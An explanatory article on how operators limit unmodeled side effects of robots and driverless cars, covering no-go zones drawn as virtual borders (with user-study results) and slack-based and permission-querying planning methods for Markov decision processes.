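# No-go zones and permitted slack: two ways for people to limit the side effects of autonomous systems

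## What is a negative side effect, and what can an operator do about it?

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an autonomous system's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects and is missing from the system's model, the internal description of the world it uses to plan. For example, a robot vacuum may chip the paint off the bottom of doors while cleaning the floor, or a driverless car may arrive on time but soak pedestrians by driving fast through a puddle. In both cases, the system does its job but causes harm that its designers did not include in the model.

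The operator, meaning the user, owner or public authority that sets limits for a system already in service, often has to deal with its negative side effects. Operators can seldom rewrite the software, but they have two simpler remedies. They can put certain places or actions off limits, creating a no-go zone. Or they can let the system do its task somewhat worse, up to a stated amount called its slack, so that it has room to avoid harm.

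### Why a sound objective is not enough

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, gives a well-known early statement of the problem. In its example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward covers only the box. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but would then need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the room. A system whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

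Amodei and colleagues attribute negative side effects to wrong objective functions. The computer scientists Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue instead that a system can pursue a legitimate objective, one that agrees with what its user wants, and still do damage because it lacks knowledge of its surroundings. Designers model what the task needs and tend to leave out unrelated details. A box-pushing robot's model includes the time each push takes but may omit what a box does to a rug. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) make "unmodeled" part of the definition of a negative side effect.

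Some of this disagreement is about words, since one can nearly always describe a rug the system doesn't know about as a term missing from its objective. But the distinction affects who can fix the problem. The designer has to correct a wrong objective, and a new reward function needs extensive testing, perhaps with the system out of service. An operator may be able to fill a gap in the system's knowledge with one fact about one room.

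Designers don't fill the gaps beforehand partly because side effects are hard to foresee. Systems also end up in places unlike the ones where their makers tested them, and people differ, individually and by culture, in what they mind. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a case in South Korea where a robot vacuum locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and the fire department had to free her. The problem became known only after the machines had gone on sale in Asia.

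*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines side effects more widely, as any changes in the real world that a plan causes and its goal did not explicitly prescribe, whether or not anybody minds them. The narrower definition is more useful to an operator, because nobody needs to stop a robot from causing harmless or welcome changes.

### Two documented cases

In 2016 Jesse Newton, of Little Rock, Arkansas, set his Roomba to run while his family slept. The robot met pet waste on the floor and went on cleaning, as Digital Trends' *IRobot responds To Roomba ‘Poopocalypse’ complaints* recounts. By Newton's account in Fox News' *The strange tale of the Roomba 'pooptastrophe'*, the wheels left 25-foot trails, and other owners had reported the same thing in earlier years. (Saisubramanian and colleagues put their example in Florida. The press account names the man and his town,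 and looks the more reliable if the two are the same incident.)

Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public collection of such incidents, has an entry for this type of accident in which the robot completed its cleaning cycle, so the run was a success if judged by its task alone. The maker, iRobot, advertises a later model, the Roomba j7+, as able to recognise and avoid pet waste, and promises to replace any that fails to avoid the solid kind. According to Consumer Reports, the j7+ can also photograph an obstacle and send the picture to the owner, who then decides whether to create a "Keep Out Zone" there.

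In the second case, nuTonomy's driverless cars had trouble with seagulls during tests around an industrial park in Boston. Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, who told the Boston Globe that the software could ignore one bird as too small to matter but treated a flock as a single big object. The company had not encountered the birds in its earlier tests in Singapore. Avoiding obstacles was a reasonable objective, but the software lacked the information that gulls fly off when a car creeps towards them.

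Accounts differ on how badly the gulls held up the cars. Jalopnik reported that the cars slowed down and crept forward until the birds left. Oregon State University records that the cars could not continue until the human driver took over, and dates the incident to September 2018, which is when a later news article appeared. But nuTonomy (2017) had already told the City of Boston that its cars had repeatedly encountered seagulls and "now identify them correctly", so the earlier, milder account deserves more trust.

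The gulls are a slightly awkward example because the main loss was to the task itself, since the car was late. The example also shows a limit on what operators can do. A fixed line on a map doesn't help with moving birds, and letting the car arrive later would not have made its software account for the fact that gulls fly away. Both remedies require that a person or a system has already worked out what the harm is and when it happens.

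### Seven ways in which side effects differ

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort negative side effects by seven properties. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes pedestrians; a car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | New paint covers marks on a wall; a broken vase stays broken |
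| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | One road to the destination has puddles; every road has them |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A rug covers most of the floor; a rug covers one corner |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips scratches the wall in only 20% of its slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors register a scratch, but its model has no entry for scratches as damage |
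| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or leaves it intact | A vacuum caught in hair stops; a vacuum that smears waste finishes its cycle |

Exclusivity affects how easily designers notice a side effect. A side effect that stops the task is relatively easy to notice because the task fails. Designers tend to miss the ones that leave the task intact, and most of the research concerns those.

For an operator choosing a remedy, severity and avoidability matter most.

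The most severe side effects, such as a car missing a construction worker's signals, call for suspending the service, redesigning the model and testing it again at length. A household setting can't adequately fix them. The mildest are nuisances that people can largely ignore. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects lie in between, bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to withdraw the product. We can't infer the true proportions from a collection of incidents drawn from news stories and research papers. Still, an operator's own remedies are most useful for these intermediate side effects. Severity also affects the choice between no-go zones and slack. Slack gives the task priority and reduces harm only as far as the allowance permits, so the same researchers call their slack method unsuitable for safety-critical consequences. If a robot might injure someone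 on the stairs, the owner wants it kept off the stairs, however much longer the task takes.

Whether a side effect is avoidable depends on both the task and its surroundings. It is avoidable if at least one way of completing the task does not cause it. If every road to the destination has puddles, the splashing is unavoidable, and a strict ban on puddles leaves the car no permitted route. Slack can still help, because a somewhat slower trip may go through fewer puddles. Even when a side effect is avoidable, avoiding it may take much longer. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that if a robot needs ten times as long to keep off a rug, its user may prefer to put up with some dirt.

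Neither remedy works when the harm is both severe and unavoidable, because a ban blocks the task and slack allows some of the harm. The operator can then either leave the system switched off or change its surroundings so that its ordinary behaviour does less damage, for example by rolling up the rug in a home. Researchers call the second option environment shaping.

### How a planning system compares its options

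Much of the research on slack describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with four parts: the states the system can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward or cost for each step. For a robot pushing a box, a state might be the positions of the robot and the box on a grid. The actions are pushes in various directions. A push usually moves the box one square but sometimes slips, and its cost is the time it takes.

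A policy is a rule that tells the system which action to take in each state. It holds more than a route does, because it also covers what to do after a slip. Since slips are a matter of chance, the same policy takes longer on some runs than on others, and planners compare policies by expected cost: the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that a passage takes 5 minutes on nine runs out of ten and 15 minutes on the tenth. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 minutes. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. (Many papers maximise expected reward instead. If the reward is minus the number of minutes, the result is the same.)

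Saisubramanian and colleagues use "primary policy" to mean the best policy for the model as the designers built it. They describe side effects with a separate function, N(ζ, E), which gives the probability that the side effect occurs on trajectory ζ in environment E. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A second function gives the penalty, which also depends on θ, how much the user tolerates.

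In the settings studied, the system starts with no knowledge of either function. The planner therefore rates two policies that take equally long as equally good, even if one ruins a carpet. Because θ is specific to the user, a designer could know everything about boxes and rugs and still not know how to specify it for a particular household.

Some side effects show up immediately after a single action in a single state. The 2022 paper calls such states "susceptible". The squares of a rug are an example, and a map can be useful here because the harm occurs in specific places.

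### The two remedies

A no-go zone is a place, or a set of actions, that the operator puts off limits to the system. The system plans as before, but only among policies that stay out of the zone. On a household robot, the owner typically marks the zone on a map in an app. The operator has to know where the harm happens but does not have to quantify how bad it is. As long as the zone is in the right position and the system respects it, the robot is guaranteed to stay out, but its performance on the task is not guaranteed. A detour may add seconds or half an hour, depending on the layout of the room, and sometimes no permitted route exists.

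Slack is the largest loss in expected task performance that the system may accept in order to reduce side effects, measured in the task's own units, such as minutes. It relaxes a lexicographic ordering, in which the planner optimises the first objective before it considers the second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that under a strict ordering, an infinitesimal gain on the first objective outranks a large gain on the second. A robot that ranks speed above clean rugs would soil an entire rug to save one second. With slack, the planner may give up a little speed, within the allowance, for a cleaner rug. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) applied slack to side effects in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*. Their 2022 paper explains that they prefer it to a single combined score because minutes of pushing and the price of cleaning a rug come in different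 units, and the weights for combining them are tricky to set and may guarantee nothing about the task. Slack guarantees that the expected task loss stays within the allowance, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on damage to the rug. It also requires more information than a zone does, since the planner needs some measure of the damage before it can reduce it.

### A box, a room and a rug

This invented example has a layout similar to the box-pushing problem in the 2022 paper. A robot has to push a box across a room where a rug covers part of the floor. The box soils every rug square it crosses, and each soiled square counts as 5 units of damage. The robot can take three routes.

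| Route | Expected time | Rug squares crossed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 minutes | 4 | 20 |
| Second | 11 minutes | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 14 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The robot's original model contains the times but nothing about the rug, so its primary policy is to take the direct route. Soiling the rug is an avoidable side effect because the robot can get the box across by the third route without soiling it.

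Suppose the owner declares the whole rug a no-go zone. This rules out both the direct route and the second route, because the ban applies even to a route that crosses only one square of the rug. Only the 14-minute route remains, so the owner has to accept four extra minutes on every run.

With slack, the owner instead decides how many minutes beyond the original ten are acceptable. The second route takes one extra minute and the third takes four. An owner who is willing to wait one extra minute for a cleaner rug, but not four, can express that preference with slack but not by banning the whole rug.

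## How does a person mark a no-go zone for a robot?

A robot can rarely work out for itself where it shouldn't go. Its sensors may not distinguish a flat rug from bare floor, and no sensor can detect that a bedroom is private. So the owner draws a virtual border, a line or polygon on the robot's map that the robot treats as a wall. Between 2017 and 2020, the computer scientist Dennis Sprute and his colleagues in Minden and Magdeburg, Germany, worked out how to turn a person's gesture into such a border and had volunteers test several ways of drawing one.

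### From a line on the floor to a detour

Robots of this kind navigate with an occupancy grid map, which divides the floor into small square cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something solid. In practice, most maps use only three values, with 0 for free, 1 for occupied and −1 for unknown. In most of the experiments below, each cell measured 2.5 cm by 2.5 cm, so a carpet of 2 m by 1.25 m covers 80 × 50 = 4,000 cells. These cells all start as free because the robot can drive over a carpet.

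The robot makes the map by driving around with a laser scanner, fitting each new scan to the earlier ones while estimating its own position. Later it works out where it is by comparing new scans with the finished map, which roboticists call localisation.

Sprute (2020), in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace*, defines a virtual border as a triple, V = (P, s, δ). P is a chain of at least two points on the floor. The chain can form a closed polygon, such as one around a carpet, or an open separating curve, such as a line across a doorway. The software extends both ends of an open curve in straight lines until they divide the map in two. The seed point s is any point in the area the owner wants to close off, and δ is the occupancy value for that area, which is 1 for a ban.

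The software then writes the border into the map in three steps:

1. It sets every cell under the line to δ, which creates a wall one cell thick.
2. Starting from the seed point, it collects all the cells it can reach through cells of the same value. On a carpet this spreads from free cell to free cell and stops at the new wall.
3. It sets the collected cells to δ and leaves the rest of the map as it was.

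The new map M′ has M′(x, y) = δ for every cell in the collected area and M′(x, y) = M(x, y) everywhere else. An owner can add as many zones as the home needs by applying each new border to the latest map.

From here on the robot needs no special rule about carpets. Its global planner, which works out the whole route in advance, gives occupied cells a high penalty and free cells a low one, then looks for the path to the goal with the lowest total penalty. It therefore plans around the carpet as it would around a cupboard. In *Virtual Borders*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017) demonstrated this by sending a robot to a red cube on the far side of a carpet. The planned path crossed the carpet, the shortest way, until they drew the border, and then it went round. In the example of the box and the rug, a polygon round the rug with the seed point inside it leaves only the 14-minute route.

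A second program, the local planner, adjusts the route while the robot is moving if the sensors detect an obstacle, such as a person. Sprute's design adds the border to the global planner's map because the sensors can't detect it. If the local planner relied on the sensors alone, a robot swerving around a person might cross the corner of a zone, so a careful developer would give the local planner the same map.

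### In the app or in the room

Some commercial products use physical markers, such as magnetic strips on the floor or beacons that send an infrared beam across a doorway. In *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots*, Sprute, Rasch and colleagues (2017) object that strips and beacons clutter the home and can't outline an arbitrary shape.

By 2020, the usual way to mark a no-go zone for a household robot was to sketch it on the robot's map in an app. Sprute's thesis treats this method as the state of the art. The sketch can take any shape, but the owner has to match points on a bare floor plan to points in the room, which is hard where the floor has few features.

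The group therefore looked for ways to draw the zone in the room itself. Pointing with a bare hand is too imprecise. The thesis cites studies in which the average error ranged from 33 to 53 cm, which is comparable to a third of that carpet's width. The group tried three tools instead.

In the first method, the user leads the robot along the intended border with a cube that carries printed markers. The robot follows the cube and records its own path, which becomes the border. The user starts or stops the recording by turning a different marker to the camera. *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaced the cube with a laser pointer. The robot uses its camera to look for a small, round, very bright red spot and drives after it. At the end, the user turns the robot to face the area it should stay out of.

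The third tool, a tablet with a depth camera, works without the robot. The user walks around, aims the tablet at points on the floor and sees the border on the screen over the live picture of the room.

Fifteen people with little experience of robots (nine men and six women, aged 16 to 56) used each tool once to mark the 2 m by 1.25 m carpet as a no-go zone. One experienced user, a 26-year-old man, also drew ten different borders, 4 to 13 m long, five times with each tool.

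| Tool | Accuracy, 15 beginners | Time, 15 beginners | Accuracy, practised user | Time, practised user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker cube | 65.5% | 129 s | 86.6% | 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |
| Tablet | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |

The tablet was about as accurate as the laser pointer and the cube, and much faster. For a 13 m border, the practised user needed 50 seconds with the tablet, 152 with the laser pointer and 164 with the cube. The tablet is faster because the robot doesn't have to drive the whole length of the border, as it does when it follows a laser spot or a cube.

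Sprute and colleagues attribute the gap between the beginners and the practised user to experience. That is plausible, but there was only one practised user, and he drew different zones from the beginners. Zone size alone affects the score, since a ten-centimetre error lowers it less for a large zone than for a small one.

### What an accuracy of 66% means

The accuracy figures are Jaccard indices. The index divides the area that the intended zone and the drawn zone share by the area that the two cover together:

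J = |intended ∩ drawn| / |intended ∪ drawn|

A perfect drawing scores 100%, but the score depends heavily on which cells of the map are counted. The first paper on the marker cube compared every cell, including all the floor that nobody had tried to close, and reported an average of 97.9%. When Sprute and colleagues rescored the same trials on the zone alone, the average fell to 86.6%.

Even the stricter score does not distinguish a zone that is too large from one that is too small. If someone draws a rectangle round the 2 m by 1.25 m carpet and makes it about 18 cm too large on every side, the score is 66%. A rectangle about 14 cm too small on every side also scores 66%, but it leaves a third of the carpet open to the robot. The difference matters to an owner because a zone that is too large leaves some floor uncleaned or makes the robot take a longer detour, whereas one that is too small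 fails to keep the robot off the whole carpet.

The index also counts a deliberate safety margin as a mistake. The volunteers had to reproduce the edge exactly, so someone who left extra room for safety would have scored worse than someone who traced the edge.

### Help from cameras in the home

In the laser-pointer method, the user has to lead the robot to the right place and then keep the laser spot in view of its camera. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019), in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, added three ceiling cameras, a display showing the map, and voice commands. When a ceiling camera detects the laser spot, the system automatically sends the robot there. The robot's camera covers places the ceiling cameras can't see, such as the floor under a table.

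The points detected by several cameras include duplicates and stray reflections. The software groups points that lie within half a metre of each other and keeps the largest group, if it is big enough to be a border. It then replaces points less than 10 cm apart with their average and joins neighbouring points into a chain.

Fifteen participants, eleven men and four women aged 17 to 55, tried the system in an 8 m by 5 m mock-up of a home. Each drew three borders with the robot alone and the same three with the robot and the cameras.

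| Task | Border | Completed, either method | Median accuracy, robot alone | Median accuracy, with cameras | Speed-up with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the robot out of a private room | 0.70 m line | 93.3% | 97.4% | 97.1% | 2.8 times |
| Keep it off a carpet | 6.50 m polygon | 93.3% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 2.2 times |
| Confine it to a dirty corner | 3.60 m line | 86.7% | 90.6% | 87.8% | 2.2 times |

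The private room scored highest because a short line closed off about 8 square metres, which left few chances for error. The carpet, the task closest to the rug example, was the hardest to draw accurately.

Much of the time saved came from not having to lead the robot to the spot. The robot's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, so driving along the carpet's 6.5 m border took at least 32 seconds. Sprute and colleagues give no general figure for the speed-up because it depends on how much of the home the cameras cover and how far away the robot starts.

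Participants rated the system with cameras higher on all five questions, each scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The gap was widest for effort, at 4.47 against 3.13. Intuitiveness scored 4.60 against 3.60, feedback 4.33 against 3.07, ease of learning 4.60 against 3.87, and freedom from problems 4.53 against 3.80. These scores slightly overstate how well the voice control would work with a real speech recogniser, because a hidden operator carried out the spoken commands and participants faced no recognition errors.

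With each method, participants completed 91.1% of the borders. In all eight failures out of 90 attempts, the line was fine but the seed point was in the wrong place. Some participants didn't understand where to put it, particularly when confining the robot to the dirty corner, which required them to mark the rest of the room. Others weren't concentrating and noticed the mistake afterwards. If an owner draws a line across a bedroom door but puts the seed point in the hall, the robot is banned from the hall and free to roam the bedroom. The failure rate was the same with and without the display, which showed the finished map. Asking the owner to confirm in words ("keep out of the bedroom?") might catch more of these errors, though this wasn't tested in the experiment.

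*A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders* (2019) was a larger comparison of the marker cube, the laser pointer, a graphical interface and the tablet. Its 25 participants rated the tablet highest for intuitiveness, comfort, ease of learning and feedback. The laser pointer was the second most popular choice, preferred by 36%. In Sprute's thesis, however, the laser pointer alone brought no significant improvement over sketching on a map. The tablet did better than sketching, and so, on average, did the laser pointer combined with the smart-home equipment.

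People may also no longer need to draw borders around common areas. *Learning Virtual Borders through Semantic Scene Understanding and Augmented Reality* (2019) describes a system that learns from borders people have already drawn, recognises similar areas through the home's cameras and proposes a border for the user to accept. This took 2 seconds on average, whatever the length of the border, with a median accuracy of 84.6%. The system handled only a limited set of typical areas, so users would still have to draw borders around any others.

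### How a well-drawn zone fails later

A border is a set of coordinates on one map, so the robot can follow it only as accurately as it can locate itself on that map. If the robot's position estimate is 10 cm too far left, every zone in the home shifts by 10 cm. Errors in direction grow with distance, so a map turned by 2 degrees misplaces a point 5 m away by 17 cm. In the tablet experiments, someone had to align the tablet's own three-dimensional map with the robot's map by hand, and a slight mistake in this step rotated every border that the practised user drew.

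Rebuilding the map is worse because it can erase the zone. The software stores the zone as occupied cells on the map, and the robot's scanner can't detect the zone when it surveys the home again. Unless the software keeps the border separately and fits it to the new map, the zone is lost. The robot can't detect the loss, so an owner should check the zones after any remapping, especially after a reset or a house move.

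Moving furniture can cause a failure that is harder to notice, because the map on the owner's phone still looks correct. The scanner detects a chair pushed into the robot's path, and the robot drives round it. But if somebody shifts the rug by a metre, the no-go zone stays where it was, and the robot crosses the part of the rug that now lies outside it.

The zone therefore needs a margin, and a simple rule is to add up the errors that could occur together. Suppose the owner's drawing may be off by 15 cm and the robot's position by 10 cm. A margin of 25 cm would then be enough for a vacuum, because the planner already keeps the robot's body clear of occupied cells. But the robot in the running example is pushing a box, and the box does the damage. If the box sticks out 20 cm beyond the robot and the planner doesn't account for this, the margin grows to 45 cm.

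A 45 cm margin takes up a lot of floor. It turns a carpet of 2 m by 1.25 m into a zone of 2.90 m by 2.15 m, about two and a half times the area. If the carpet lies in the middle of a room 3.5 m wide, the passage on either side shrinks from 1.12 m to less than 70 cm. The margin protects the carpet but leaves the robot less room to do its task, and in a tight room it can block the only remaining route.

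### What the line leaves out

Once the software has filled in the cells, the map doesn't distinguish between a rug, a bedroom and a brick wall. It stores the location of each zone but not the owner's reason for marking it.

Sprute's thesis cites robots' cameras as a main reason for closing off bedrooms and bathrooms. A virtual border keeps the robot from driving into the bedroom, but its camera can still see in from the hall through an open door. The owner may also have to close the door or extend the zone to the part of the hall with a view of the bed. A robot with an arm could also reach over a zone marked on the floor. Since 2022, the German research funding body DFG has listed a project on restricting robots' workspaces in three dimensions, which might keep the arm out but wouldn't stop the camera from seeing in.

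A no-go zone also doesn't prevent the same harm elsewhere. If an owner marks the rug in the living room, the robot may still damage a new rug in the study.

None of the three components of a virtual border specifies a time either, so a nursery ban meant for the afternoon nap lasts all day. A manufacturer could work around this by storing two maps, one with the zone and one without, and switching between them on a schedule. The 2017 laser-pointer system couldn't remove a border at all, and Sprute and colleagues left that for later work.

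The design also allows for something milder than a ban. The experiments always set δ to 1 for a closed area, but Sprute and colleagues suggest in a footnote that 0.75 might one day mean that the robot should avoid the area unless it has to cross it. A planner could then weigh crossing a few squares of rug against taking a long detour. But δ isn't measured in minutes, so the owner in the running example can't know which value would make the robot choose the 11-minute route, and the right value would change with the layout of the room.

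## What happens when a ban is incomplete, doubtful or blocks the task?

Planners treat a no-go zone as a hard constraint by deleting the forbidden states or actions from the Markov decision process before they look for the best policy. The system then can't cross a deleted square, however much time that would save. Deleting options can't make the best plan better, but it can leave the plan unchanged, make it worse or remove every plan that does the job. All three can happen in the room with the rug.

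| What the owner bans | Best remaining route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A corner of the room that the direct route misses | Direct, 10 minutes | Plan unchanged |
| The whole rug | Third, 14 minutes | Four minutes dearer |
| The rug and the passage that the third route uses | None | No plan |

Before the robot moves, the software can work out which of these will happen, so an app could warn an owner who is about to close the last route.

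### How a planner enforces a ban

Three computer scientists at the University of Michigan, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, write the ban into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. The programme chooses a number x(s, a) for every state s and action a: how often, on average, a run takes that action in that state. If x is 0.1 for a push across a rug square, the robot makes that push once in ten runs. Leaving out a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, the problem is:

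maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), such that

- Σ x(s′, a′) = Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + 1[s′ = s₀] for every state s′
- x(s, a) = 0 for every forbidden state s and every action a

Here r is the reward (in the running example, the negative of the minutes taken) and T is the probability that an action leads from s to s′. The first condition makes the robot act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there, counting the start s₀ as one arrival, and the second condition is the ban.

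Because x must be exactly zero, the ban also rules out moves outside the zone that might slip into it. Suppose a push along the edge of the rug slips onto it 5% of the time. The planner must rule out that push, and also the 14-minute route if it depends on that push. An owner who can accept a rare slip could instead cap the expected number of visits to the rug at, say, 0.05 per run. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) mentions this softer version for settings where chance plays a part.

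Because a robot that never moves obeys every ban, the 2020 paper also requires the robot to reach its goal states often enough. "No plan" therefore means that no permitted plan completes the task. Some planners instead keep forbidden squares in the model and penalize them heavily. The two designs usually produce the same route, but when every route crosses the zone, a planner with a finite penalty may send the robot through it.

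### Lists of bans and lists of permissions

A ban protects only what somebody thought to list, just as a penalty for breaking the vase doesn't protect the walls. Zhang and colleagues point out that users lack the time, patience or foresight to go through everything in a home, and may wrongly assume that the robot has common sense. In their example, a robot leaves doors open to work faster and lets the cat out.

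The alternative is to list what the robot may enter or change and to forbid everything else. If the owner forgets an item on this list, the robot takes a needless detour or can't do the job at all, whereas it may damage an item missing from a list of bans. Forgetting a permission is usually less harmful and easier to notice, since an owner who finds the robot idle in the hall has a reason to correct the list, while a forgotten ban may come to light only when the rug is already dirty.

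Lists of permissions also cope better with change, though how well depends on whether they name places or things. A list of permitted areas protects a new vase in the study if the study isn't on the list, even if the robot has no notion of a vase. It doesn't protect a new vase in a permitted area. A list of things the robot may change would protect the vase in either room, but only if the robot's model includes it. In both papers, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model already includes every carpet, box and door that matters, and that the robot is unsure only about which of them the owner minds it changing.

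### Locked until a person releases it

Zhang and colleagues start from a list of permissions and let the robot ask for additions. Their model describes each state by features, such as the robot's position, whether each door is open and whether each carpet is clean. The robot sorts the features into three groups:

- *Free* features are ones it knows it may change, such as its own position.
- *Locked* features are ones it knows it must never change.
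- *Unknown* features are ones it has no instructions about.

The robot treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise. The best plan under these restrictions is its "safely-optimal" policy.

Asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious to the user", so the method first discards questions whose answers couldn't matter. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. Its quickest route crosses a carpet. If it may not cross the carpet, it can go through a second door, either by moving one of two boxes out of the way or by walking around them. The robot never needs to ask about a third box and a third door in the building, because no best plan would involve them, whatever the owner allowed.

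An algorithm finds the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first plans as if every unknown feature were free and notes what the plan changes, in this example the carpet. It then locks the carpet and plans again, and the new plan moves a box and opens the second door. It keeps locking combinations of the features it has found and replanning until no new features appear. The four relevant features in the example have 16 combinations, but the algorithm can skip 11 because an earlier plan already gives the answer.

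Later accounts differ from the original 2018 paper on when the robot asks. Saisubramanian and colleagues write, in both their survey and their 2022 paper, that the robot carries out a safe policy if it has one and asks the human only if it has none. The 2018 paper focuses on the opposite case, where the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once to find a better one. The 2020 paper confirms this, describing the safe plan known from the start as the major difference between the 2018 and 2020 papers. The original method is more useful to the rug's owner, because a robot that asked only when it had no safe plan would take the 14-minute route every day without mentioning that a yes about the rug would save four minutes.

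### Choosing the one question

Suppose the room also has a 12-minute route across a cable. The robot doesn't know whether it may push the box over the rug or over the cable, so for now it has to use the 14-minute route. It may ask the owner about either the rug or the cable, but not both. The better question depends on how the owner would answer each, which the robot can't know in advance.

Zhang and colleagues choose by minimax regret. The regret of a question is the time lost by asking it when another question would have led to a faster plan. For each question, the robot finds the largest regret it could suffer under any combination of the owner's wishes, and then picks the question for which this worst case is smallest:

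best question = arg min over q of [ max over q′ and c of ( time after asking q − time after asking q′ ) ]

Here q′ is a rival question and c is the set of things that the owner would in fact allow.

| What the owner would allow | Time after asking about the rug | Time after asking about the cable | Regret, rug | Regret, cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and cable | 10 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Rug only | 10 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
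| Cable only | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The robot would lose at most 2 minutes by asking about the rug but could lose 4 by asking about the cable, so it asks about the rug.

The 11-minute route, which crosses one corner square of the rug, is irrelevant here because it needs the same permission as the direct route and takes longer. If the robot treated every rug square as a separate feature, the owner could release that one square and keep the rest locked. Many owners might like this best, but it would make the list of possible questions longer.

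Minimax regret uses no probabilities. This is sensible for a robot that has just arrived in a strange house, but it can select a poor question when people's wishes are predictable. Suppose that only 5% of owners would allow a box on the rug and 95% wouldn't mind about the cable. The method would still choose to ask about the rug, which saves 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 minutes on average, even though asking about the cable saves 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 minutes.

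When the robot may ask about several features at once, the number of possible questions grows quickly. With ten relevant features and four to ask about, it has 210 sets to choose from. The method tests a small set of features first and adds others only if they appear in a worst case. Suppose several routes, ranked from best to worst, each cross a different carpet. The robot needs permission for only one carpet. If it can ask about two, it should ask about those on the two best routes, and the method establishes this after considering three carpets, however many there are.

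A simpler greedy method, which builds the question from the features of the most valuable plans, can choose a poor question. In a small example on their slides, Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask about two of three carpets. The greedy method picks the two that the best plan crosses, which leaves a worst-case regret of 10. Swapping one of them for the third carpet reduces the regret to 1, because the robot then has an alternative if the owner refuses.

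Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Walking on carpet carried no penalty, while each square of bare floor carried a random penalty of up to 1, so permission to cross carpets could reduce the robot's total penalty. The left column and top row never had carpets, so there was always a safe route. They scored each question from 0 (as good as the minimax question) to 1 (no better than asking nothing).

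The method matched an exhaustive search in every case and took much less time. The greedy method came close when the robot could ask about only a few features, and the choice hardly mattered when it could ask about nearly all of them. The gap between the two methods was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the greedy method is faster still and that random questions give considerably worse results than either. When the researchers simulated users who allowed each carpet with a fixed probability, the minimax method beat the greedy one except when that probability was close to 0 or 1.

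Permissions can also come with conditions, as when an owner doesn't mind the robot opening a door as long as it closes it again. In a version of the test with such doors, the greedy method chose two questions about one door, whether the robot could open it and whether it had to close it afterwards. The minimax method chose questions about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step and being allowed on the carpet could save more.

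A badly chosen question wastes an interruption at worst. It can't make the robot less safe, because the robot still plans with every unreleased feature locked. A wrong answer is more serious. An owner who says yes to "may I cross the cable?" while thinking of a different cable removes the protection from the one the robot asked about. Neither paper tests wrong answers, because the simulated users always know what they want and say so correctly.

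### When the robot has no safe plan to begin with

Now suppose a sofa blocks the 14-minute route and both remaining routes begin by crossing a doormat. One then crosses the rug and the other crosses the cable. The robot doesn't have permission to cross the doormat, the rug or the cable, so it can't start.

In the 2020 paper, the robot handles this situation by asking about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the owner that it can't do the job safely. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. To choose them well, it needs a probability that the owner will allow each thing it might ask about.

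Zhang and colleagues turn the search into two set-cover problems, where the task is to pick items so that every set on a list contains at least one of them. The first list has one set for each route, containing the things that route would change: {mat, rug} and {mat, cable}. The job is impossible once the owner's refusals include something from every set. The second list contains the smallest combinations of refusals that would block every route: {mat} and {rug, cable}. A safe plan exists once the owner's permissions include something from each of these sets.

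Each answer makes progress on one list or the other. A simple rule scores a question by the share of each list that it is expected to settle. Say the owner will allow the mat with probability 0.5, and the rug and the cable with probability 0.6 each:

- Mat: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75
- Rug or cable: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5

The robot asks about the mat first, since a refusal would end the matter at once. It then needs 1.7 questions on average. A robot that began with the most promising route and its likeliest permission would ask about the rug or the cable first and need 2.24. (The probabilities and results are from the paper, whose example has the same structure with unnamed features.)

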